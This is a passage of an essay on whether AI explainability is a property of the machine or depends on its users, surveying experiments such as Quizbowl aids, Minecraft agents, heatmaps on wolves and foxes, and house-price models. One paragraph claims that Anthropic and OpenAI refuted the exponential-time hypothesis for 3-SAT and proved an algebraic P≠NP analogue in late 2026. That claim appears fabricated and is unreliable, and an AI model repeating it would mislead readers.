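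### Experts and beginners

Quizbowl is a trivia game in which players see a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, paired each player with a program that searched Wikipedia and old questions for a match. The program could display three kinds of help: its top ten guesses with their scores, highlights on the words in the question that produced the match, and the matching passages, called "evidence". Each could be on or off, giving eight combinations, and every player saw different combinations on different questions.

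The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts (the experts), who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowd workers (the novices), who answered 600. Experts' accuracy improved most with highlights, and novices' with evidence. Experts benefited further from seeing the two together, but novices did not. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can look away from the question and can judge whether a passage is relevant.

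This is a reversal, but competition could account for some of the difference, because the experts played against each other while the novices played alone and had more freedom to read. The ranking of the aids also depended on the measure, since highlights helped both groups most in answering earlier. With the computer's help, novices became too bold, interrupting about as early as the experts did but giving the right answer less often.

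A player with every aid switched off saw nothing from the program, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the machine's answer. One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. The passage explaining the program's guess named Thoreau, which was also a very good clue. Three experts who saw the passage answered correctly before the question was half over. No expert who didn't see it answered correctly before 72 per cent of the question had appeared.

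In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used a software teammate whose decisions could be explained completely. It gathered and crafted materials for participants, who were building an 89-piece house in the video game Minecraft. The agent followed small decision trees that the researchers had written by hand, each with four outcomes. Participants saw either no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

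In one experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand the agent's decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. But only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the agent would do next.

In the other experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house, first alone and then three times with the agent. Their solo times fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues labelled experts (17 people) and novices (13 people). The novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the tree or with no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's inference about what they were doing as well as its own decisions.

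In this study the machine stayed the same and the tree described its decisions faithfully, yet an explanation that helped novices appears to have hindered experts. Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already anticipate a cooperative agent, so reading the display took them more time than it saved. The evidence is modest. The participants were a small group of 18- to 23-year-olds, the researchers divided them into novices and experts only after seeing their times, and the comparison for experts combined both kinds of explanation.

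The results are also a problem for the performance view. The tree helped participants understand the agent best, and both groups rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see the tree. But it did not help either group build faster. If build time measures explainability, the agent became less explainable to experts when they could see its decision rule.

### Two subjects, one familiar and one not

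Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used tasks on two subjects to vary how much participants knew. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about the first subject.

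Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. A control group saw only the prediction. Other groups also saw which features influenced the model's predictions, how much each feature contributed to that particular prediction, the most similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin asked whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, their awareness of when it was uncertain, and their trust calibration, which means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

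On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, feature contributions achieved more of the aims than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, according to the abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?*. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports the same pattern in three experiments, and feature contributions kept their advantage when the model was more complex.

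A ranking with feature contributions at the top would be consistent with both tasks, so the results aren't a reversal. But a forester couldn't learn from that ranking whether even the best explanation was worth having. The tasks also differed in their data and models, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

The finding suggests that explanations work when people know more, which seems to conflict with the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues. There, explanations helped people with fake hotel reviews but not with beer reviews, which they could judge well on their own, suggesting that explanations work when people know less. But people can be familiar with a subject without knowing the answer. For example, most people have some idea why a person might reoffend, even if they can't predict who will.

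### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six heatmap methods on three sets of images, with 1,150 participants in all. Each set represented a different use of explanations:

- To represent the search for a bias, they used photographs of huskies and wolves, and a classifier that decided by the background, snow or grass, instead of the animal.
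- To represent learning an unfamiliar skill from a machine, they used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape.
- To represent understanding failures, they used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's verdicts, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted its verdicts on seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps during the test kept participants from reading the verdict off the picture. The experiment measured simulatability, so participants scored a point for correctly predicting a verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

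A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who saw its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of a group that saw none, combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. One group saw a placebo, a heatmap of the parts of the image that would normally catch the eye, calculated without the classifier.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
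| Occlusion (hiding parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Participants correctly predicted 84 per cent of the model's decisions about huskies and wolves in the last round when they had Grad-CAM heatmaps, compared with 63 per cent without heatmaps. But Grad-CAM had the lowest utility of all the methods on the foxes. Saliency tied for last among the six real methods on the wolves, tied for first on the leaves and ranked first on the foxes.

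Most of that apparent reversal could be noise. On the foxes, the differences between the groups were not significant, and on the leaves Saliency was ahead of Grad-CAM by only 0.03. There is better evidence that heatmaps helped a great deal in one setting, a little in another and not detectably in the third. Someone who thinks explainability is a property of the system could also point out that the wolf and fox classifiers were different networks, so each might have its own fixed explainability. Even so, a buyer couldn't assume that a heatmap method that scored well on wolves would work on foxes.

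Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. For the wolves, the location was nearly enough, since a red patch on the snow reveals the rule. If the heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the participant still has to work out which feature of the ears matters. Across methods and image sets, heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This correlation comes from only three sets of images, but an engineer can calculate the similarity without recruiting participants. So even if usefulness depends on the task, it may sometimes be possible to predict it without a trial.

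Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a heatmap marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to participants than those that did poorly, and if anything were slightly less useful.

The placebo did not clearly help participants here, unlike the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment. Trusting the classifier's verdict more does not help participants predict it, so a heatmap can help with this task only if it shows how the classifier works.

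### Rules that helped with one move and harmed with another

Trials of Michie's ultra-strong criterion always compare people who learn from a program with people who study only the data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first successful trial in 2018. Participants could not learn a concept about relations from examples alone, but they could apply the definition a machine had learned. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that how well people understood such definitions depended on how complex they were and whether they used meaningful names or anonymous symbols.

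The trials by Ai and colleagues are a cleaner test of the property view than the heatmap experiment, because one program explained one game to one group of people. The trials measure an explanation's effect much as Guo and colleagues measure behavioural value, but they test people on new examples after a short period of study.

Ai and colleagues' program learned rules for noughts and crosses. Three early trials, with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and crowd workers, showed no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults already knew the game and that the pupils were overwhelmed. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding three territories on one island or three with the same resource. It has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

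Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced the original 15 again, rotated or flipped. During training, everyone found out which moves were correct, and half also saw the program's rules in words and pictures. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 crowd workers with middling initial scores. The rules refer to "pairs", meaning two of a player's pieces in a line whose third place is still empty.

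| Position | What the rule tells the player to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | make the move that wins | no clear effect |
| Win in two moves | make two pairs and leave the opponent none | better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | make one pair, so that a two-move win follows the opponent's reply | performance fell (p = 0.005) |

A single score for this program's explanations would average a benefit and a harm. Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation that is too complicated to take in does harm, because people remember only part of it. An explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. For example, the rule for winning in one move is easy to understand, but a player who follows it still has to look for the winning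 move.

They estimate the first limit by treating a learner as someone who searches through possible rules. If a learner can handle at most n clauses, the number of possible rules is

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, each extra clause multiplies the number by 32. The crowd workers' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of two clauses, which gives 1,024 possible rules. A group of students seemed able to manage four, which gives about a million. The three-move rule takes seven clauses when written out in full, or about 34 billion, so it was too complicated for both groups.

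The evidence doesn't justify the formula's precision. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from participants in the same experiment that they then used the limits to explain, and their analysis of performance included only nine students, too few to show any significant effect. But the theory clearly makes an explanation's effect depend on who uses it, since the same seven-clause rule could be harmless to a group that could handle eight clauses. The second limit depends on the rule and the task, and an engineer could estimate it by counting steps.

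The 2025 trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* varied the learners and the tasks. Participants learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If one of eight parts is faulty, a test that divides them four and four always rules out half, while a test of one part usually rules out only that part. Participants then worked on circuits, a blocked system of water pipes and a search for a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy. One group learned alone, another read short explanations by experts, and a third read explanations that language models had written from rules a program had learned.

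The short explanations helped people who had done better at the start. The explanations by language models gave no advantage over learning alone, although other language models had rated them higher for qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The property view depends on scores of this kind, which describe the explanation itself and don't require testing it on readers, but in this trial they favoured the less helpful text. The results are exploratory, and the language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well write better lessons.

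A short explanation helped the weaker players in Minecraft but the stronger learners in the circuit trial. A cognitive window could account for both results. The Minecraft experts may have found the display more work than managing without it, while the weaker learners in the circuit trial may have been unable to take in even a short text. This interpretation came after the results, and the window would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which group an explanation would help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same idea to research and suggests that different scientists may need different explanations of a machine's discovery.

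### What the reader has to bring

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of why the reader of an explanation matters. It distinguishes three things a person might understand: the correct answers to the task (f), the model's answers (g), and the model's errors (z), which are the cases where f and g differ. A heatmap or a counterfactual comes from g alone, so it can help people predict the model's answers but adds no information about which of those answers are correct.

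Chen and colleagues' main theorem covers people who can already see the model's prediction. It shows that, without assumptions about what these people know about the task, an explanation computed from the model can't improve their understanding of the correct answers or of the model's errors. The proof uses a causal diagram. Once the input and the model are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, so it is statistically independent of the correct answer. They also assume that the model has already made the best prediction it can, so the explanation can't contain a better answer that the model overlooked. Complementary performance is therefore impossible on tasks where people don't already know the answers, unless they have relevant intuitions.

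Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. The model labels a text "sports" and highlights "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of letters with sports, and may get better at predicting the model's labels. But it can't tell whether "basketball" is a good reason for the label, so its best policy is to accept every label. If the model had highlighted "the" instead, a human reader would see at once that this was a bad reason.

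A reader may suspect an error because they recognise that a feature shouldn't matter, such as a defendant's race in predicting reoffending, or that it should matter in the opposite direction. But such intuitions can be wrong. In the fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of deception, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the word as irrelevant might reject a correct verdict. The explanation would help only a reader who worked out why the word mattered, and who could then use that reason to judge later reviews.

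The theorem covers less than its conclusion suggests. It concerns a single case and a reader whose knowledge stays fixed, so it leaves out what people learn from feedback. It also doesn't cover explanations that include facts about the model's record. If the alien learned that the model was usually wrong on two-topic problems when it highlighted "basketball", the alien could choose the other topic. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information.

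They also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers invented the model's predictions and explanations. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which put those participants in a position rather like the alien's. This group agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names. Half of the predictions were deliberately odd, for example that a young person with a master's degree earned little, and only people who knew what the features meant could notice.

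The most informative comparison kept the prediction the same and changed only the explanation. Among participants who expected income to rise with both age and education, and education to matter more, 91 per cent agreed with a plausible prediction when the model highlighted education, and 84 per cent agreed when it highlighted age (p = 0.017). This shows that a prediction is more convincing when its explanation fits the reader's beliefs. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

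Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation is useless to an ideal reasoner who already has all the relevant information and knows what it implies. Chen and colleagues proved that it is also useless to someone who knows nothing about the task. Explanations of this kind can therefore improve decisions only for people who know enough to judge the machine's reasons but not enough to do without them. That would account for the apparent conflict over familiar subjects. Beer reviewers mostly knew the answer already, people judging forests may have known too little to assess a reason, and people judging defendants had beliefs they could check the model against.

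It is hard to guess where people fall in this range, even on a simple task. Only 70 of the 136 participants who saw the words "age" and "education" held both beliefs about income that the researchers had expected.

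## Is any part of explainability fixed by the machine alone?

Some facts about a machine are the same for everyone, although an explanation's value depends heavily on what its reader already knows. The clearest examples concern how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Suppose a hospital diagnoses pneumonia with a small decision tree:

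- If the film shows a cloudy area, the tree diagnoses pneumonia if the patient has a fever. If she has no fever, it diagnoses pneumonia only if her blood oxygen is low.
- If the film shows no cloudy area, the tree diagnoses pneumonia only if her oxygen is low and she has a cough.

A patient has a cloudy area, low oxygen and a cough, but no fever, so the tree's diagnosis is pneumonia. Her doctor asks how few of these facts would have to be different for the diagnosis to change. Three of the tree's six endpoints are labeled "no pneumonia", so a program can compare the patient with each of those.

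| Endpoint that says "no pneumonia" | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| cloudy area, no fever, normal oxygen | oxygen |
| no cloudy area, low oxygen, no cough | cloudy area and cough |
| no cloudy area, normal oxygen | cloudy area and oxygen |

The answer is one fact, her oxygen. A tree with a thousand endpoints needs at most a thousand such comparisons, so answering the question still takes little computation as the tree grows.

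Now suppose the hospital uses an ensemble, in which many trees vote and the majority decides. A change that flips one tree's vote may flip another's back, so the program has to consider the trees together. Three trees with six endpoints each have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of endpoints. With 100 such trees, the number of combinations has 78 digits. A clever program can skip many of them, but probably no program can answer the question quickly for every ensemble. The question is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

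*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares five such questions for single models and ensembles. In the table below, "quick" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The linear models here answer yes or no by checking whether a weighted total of their inputs passes a threshold.

| Question about one output | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
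|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts alone guarantee the output? | quick | hard | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | quick | hard | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | harder still | quick | harder still |
| How often would it stay the same if the other facts varied? | quick | hard | hard | hard |
| What is each feature's Shapley value? | quick | hard | hard | hard |

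A sufficient reason is a set of facts S that guarantees the model's output. Formally, f(x_S ; z) = f(x) for every z, where f is the model, x is the patient's data, x_S is her values for the facts in S, and z is any combination of values for the remaining facts. The formula has no variable for the person who asks, so if a question about sufficient reasons is hard to answer, it is hard for the doctor, the patient and the vendor's engineers alike.

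The table also shows that a decision tree explains itself less fully than is usually thought. The patient's path through the tree includes three facts: the cloudy area, the lack of fever and the low oxygen. But the cloudy area and low oxygen are enough, because she would have got the same diagnosis with a fever. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. It is easy for a linear model, since a program can add the most influential facts one by one until the rest can't reverse the result. The tree is easier when the question is how often the output would stay the same. Each endpoint of a tree covers a known share of cases, so a program only has to add up shares, whereas for a linear model it may have to count a vast number of combinations. (If the weights are small whole numbers, the linear model's two hard questions also become quick to answer.) So neither kind of model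 is easier to explain in general, but which one is easier for a given question doesn't depend on who asks it.

Some of the results are counterintuitive. Using few trees makes an ensemble easy to explain, even if the trees are deep, but making the trees smaller in a large ensemble doesn't. Combining just two linear models is enough to make the first two questions in the table hard. A group of neural networks is no harder to explain than a single one, because a program can quickly merge the group into one network.

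These results depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that this is still unproved. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI's proof of an algebraic analogue in November 2026. Bassan and colleagues also call the gap between trees and ensembles exponential, which now looks too strong because in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, that refute the hypothesis that it takes exponential time.

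The more important limitation is that the results concern producing an explanation, not understanding it. A tree with a million endpoints is too large for any doctor to read, but it is classed as "quick", just like the hospital's tree with six. Bassan and colleagues take the term "computational interpretability" from earlier work, which introduced it to distinguish producing explanations from human understanding. "Hard" also describes the worst case, and a program may explain a particular ensemble easily.

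Calling a model interpretable is a poor guide to how hard its explanations are to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found that some explanations take an impractical amount of computation even for models usually called interpretable, including decision trees and lists of rules. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) found that for additive models, which add up a separate score for each feature, the difficulty also depends on what kind of inputs the model accepts. In the relational definition's terms, computational difficulty depends on the system and on the aspect someone wants explained, but not on the addressee.

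### Models built to be read

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for building explainability into the machine. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that organisations making serious decisions should use models people can read, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

Her central claim is that such added explanations must sometimes be wrong. If a simple model reproduced everything a black box did, nobody would need the black box. If the simple model agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which those are. An explanation can also predict the outputs well but give the wrong reasons. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation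 that mentions only race could match many of the predictions even though the program never uses race.

This argument works against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't rule out a true statement about a single output. "The cloudy area and the low oxygen were enough" is exactly right about the patient above and much shorter than the tree. But the complexity results suggest that such exact statements may take too much computation to produce for complicated models, which gives Rudin's conclusion some independent support.

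She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. A judge who reads the rules can see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team made larger gains by reading the results, which helped them find and correct errors in the data. Her claim is strongest when each column of the data already means something, as in these examples. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, where it is also much harder to say what a readable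 model would be.

A three-rule model has three rules whoever looks at it, which makes the property view attractive. But Rudin, who argues for building readable models, calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and says that it can have no all-purpose definition. Having few terms helps in some fields and not in others. In her account, interpretable models usually share a restricted form that makes them useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the field. Her argument therefore doesn't require the property view, since the designer still has to know who will read the model.

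### Rankings that hold across tests

Experiments with people could also reveal a property of the machine. If very different tests rank the same machines in the same order, the simplest explanation is that the machines differ in something all the tests measure.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) looked for a part of explainability fixed by the machine alone in six networks that process images. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for use in many tasks. The researchers extracted features from each network, which are patterns in its internal signals that respond to something in an image, such as a traffic light. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature strongly, with heatmaps showing where it responded. Some then clicked where they expected it to respond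 in a new image. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions fitted the pictures and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
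| ViT-S (labelled images, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The three scores ranked the networks similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84. The ranking did not follow capability, since all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size that had learned from labels. Colin and colleagues conclude that the scores probably measure "a stable property of the representations". They also found that the more a network's features responded to small, confined areas of an image, the better people did at pointing (a correlation of 0.91) and at describing (0.99 for fit). A program can calculate how confined the responses are from the heatmaps, without any participants.

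This is some of the best evidence for the property view, but six networks are very few. The researchers say that interpretability is largely unrelated to capability, since none of its correlations with performance was significant. Yet the correlation between how well descriptions fit and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which would be a strong negative relationship if it held up with more networks. The readers were all native English speakers recruited online, so the experiment shows that the ranking holds across different tasks but doesn't show whether it would hold for other kinds of readers.

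Rankings of this kind are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier test by other researchers, participants chose which of two images would activate a part of a network, and scored 83 per cent for one network and 80 per cent for another. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with nearly uninformative examples, and people still scored 60.0 and 53.6 per cent, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. The second network's original score was further above this baseline than the first's, which reverses the ranking.

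Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, found similar consistency with sets of rules. Participants used rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted the rules' recommendation, checked a suggested one, or worked out whether changing one fact would matter. Correct answers took about 6 seconds longer for each new intermediate concept and about 1 second longer for each extra line, while repeating terms had no clear effect. This order was the same for food and medicine, and broadly the same for all three tasks. However, the researchers excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions. The averages therefore omit people who could not follow the rules at all, for whom the models were least explainable.

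### Do better scores mean better understanding?

Faithfulness is the measure developers use most among those that can be taken from the machine alone, without involving users. The 2022 experiment with wolves, leaves and foxes found no sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful, but its heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only faithfulness.

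Researchers generated wavy lines, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random place among random ups and downs. A simulated AI put lines with the hidden peak in class A and lines with the hidden valley in class B. A heatmap marked a stretch of each line as important. For some participants it covered the hidden feature completely, and for others it was shifted sideways to cover only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it. The heatmap did not show the class, so participants had to look at the shape of the line underneath. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

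| Heatmap overlap with the hidden feature | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did significantly worse at 70 and 55 per cent faithfulness than at 100, but the relationship wasn't linear. The data ruled out a drop of ten points or more between 70 and 55 per cent, and didn't show whether 85 per cent was worse than 100. A hospital comparing products with faithfulness scores of 70 and 55 might pay extra for a difference its doctors wouldn't notice.

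Even completely faithful heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did no better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. People's sense of understanding was also unreliable. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent said they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance.

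The experiment included no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. The setting was also deliberately artificial, with no real AI and no prior knowledge for participants to use. A doctor, by contrast, might notice that a heatmap is slightly off and look at the shadow next to it.

Simplicity has predicted what people can do better than faithfulness has, at least for simulatability. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same details of each flat, and the rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the flats, so the conditions differed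 almost only in how the model looked.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The first group understood their model better, but on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature black box. On average, they would have done better by accepting the model's price.

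The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it overvalued an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Most surprisingly, people who could see the weights, and so could have spotted the reason, corrected this estimate less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). A further experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Two more experiments suggest that the cause was information overload. When people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model's prediction, those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The harm therefore came from the order of the steps and what was on the screen, not from the model's formula. A manufacturer could correctly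 say that most buyers would find the two-feature model easy to predict, but could not promise on that basis that they would catch its mistakes.

### Machine tests first, people afterwards

One practical response is to use machine-side measures to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose this for medical devices. All of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. They define explainability as an "ability of an AI model" to translate its internal reasoning into a form humans can understand, and they assess it in a fixed order:

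1. Consistency: does the explanation stay similar when the image changes slightly, for example because the patient moved?
2. Plausibility: does it point to what an expert would consider relevant?
3. Fidelity, another name for faithfulness: does it match what the model actually used?
4. Usefulness: do medical professionals work better or faster with it?

A program can run the first three checks on existing images, but the last one takes doctors' time. The order saves that time by eliminating poor explanations early. To demonstrate the method, Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of heatmap on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the true position of every lesion was known. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers rotated the image or lowered the radiation dose, even where the model's accuracy remained stable. Ablation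 CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The researchers didn't test usefulness, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the better heatmaps would help a radiologist.

This kind of screening works only if the early checks don't discard useful explanations, so checking plausibility before fidelity is risky. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and so score badly on plausibility. A strict screener would discard it before any doctor saw it, even though it would expose a broken classifier. It would be safer to check fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a warning about the model.

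Passing the checks doesn't guarantee much either. For example, a heatmap that always marked the same spot would be perfectly consistent. The framework leaves developers to set and justify their own pass marks for each application. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that a minimum pass mark for fidelity could be valuable, but that small differences above or below it may not matter much to users.

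### A disposition, like solubility

Sugar is soluble even in a dry jar. It would dissolve if someone put it in water, because of how its molecules are arranged. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that has its basis in the object but is defined by reference to something outside it.

Explainability could be a disposition too. A machine would then be explainable if typical users, working in normal conditions with the explanations it provides, would come to understand it because of facts about the machine. Those facts might include how many rules it has, how many new concepts a reader must learn, or how confined its features are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come close to this view when they call interpretability a "latent property" that designers can influence through factors such as the number of features, but that researchers can observe only through what people do.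 They add that user behaviour, rather than the model builder's intuitions, should define what counts as interpretable.

Much of the property view is consistent with this account. The hospital's classifier is still explainable at night when nobody is reading films, and engineers can make it more explainable by redesigning it. ISO/IEC 22989 can still describe explainability as a property of an AI system. A manufacturer can also test for it before selling the product, provided the test includes people like the buyers. Once enough trials have shown that a measure of the machine alone predicts how well those people do, the measure could replace some later trials.

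The relational view is right about how to define explainability. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so a chemist who reports its solubility has to name the liquid. Similarly, anyone who says a classifier is explainable has to name the users and what they should be able to do. The two-feature model of flat prices was highly explainable to people who wanted to predict its output, but no better than a black box for people who had to catch its mistakes. The model has at least two dispositions, and a single explainability score can't describe both.

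On this account, the performance view is right that trials with people are the final test, but good performance is only evidence of explainability. A sugar lump sealed in wax is still soluble, even though it doesn't dissolve. Similarly, in the experiments on flat prices, people missed mistakes with one screen layout that they noticed with another.

The weak point of the disposition account is the phrase "typical users", because users vary far more than water does. The Minecraft players and Quizbowl contestants responded differently to the same help depending on their experience. The account is useful if a few trials can predict the results for other users and tasks, but if every group and every task needs its own trial, it only restates the relational view in more technical language. Lage and colleagues found an order of difficulty that held across several tasks, which is encouraging, but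 their finding covers only people who had passed the same practice questions.

A manufacturer could still write an honest label. For example, it might report that radiologists who read chest films daily, given two minutes and the standard display, correctly predicted the classifier's output on 85 of 100 new films with the heatmap and 70 without it. The label would describe the product, and a hospital could use it to compare products tested in the same way. It would be much less useful to a hospital where junior doctors read the films, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the trial after redesigning the screen.

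## Can people and machines succeed together without understanding?

A hospital would probably also want such a label to show how many films doctors and the classifier get right together. That number can rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding. A doctor may benefit from a confidence score alone, or she may defer more often to a classifier that is more accurate than she is. Even random heatmaps helped people spot fake hotel reviews. Critics of the performance view take such cases to show that task success is the wrong measure of explainability. Defenders can answer most of these cases by measuring success more carefully, but the objection about what counts as the task is harder to answer.

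### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone at a copier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

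| Favour | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, empty reason | Agreed, real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a big one. Ellen Langer and colleagues think people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour if it comes with a reason, until agreeing takes some effort. If so, a placebo explanation should work better on someone choosing a film than on a doctor signing a diagnosis.

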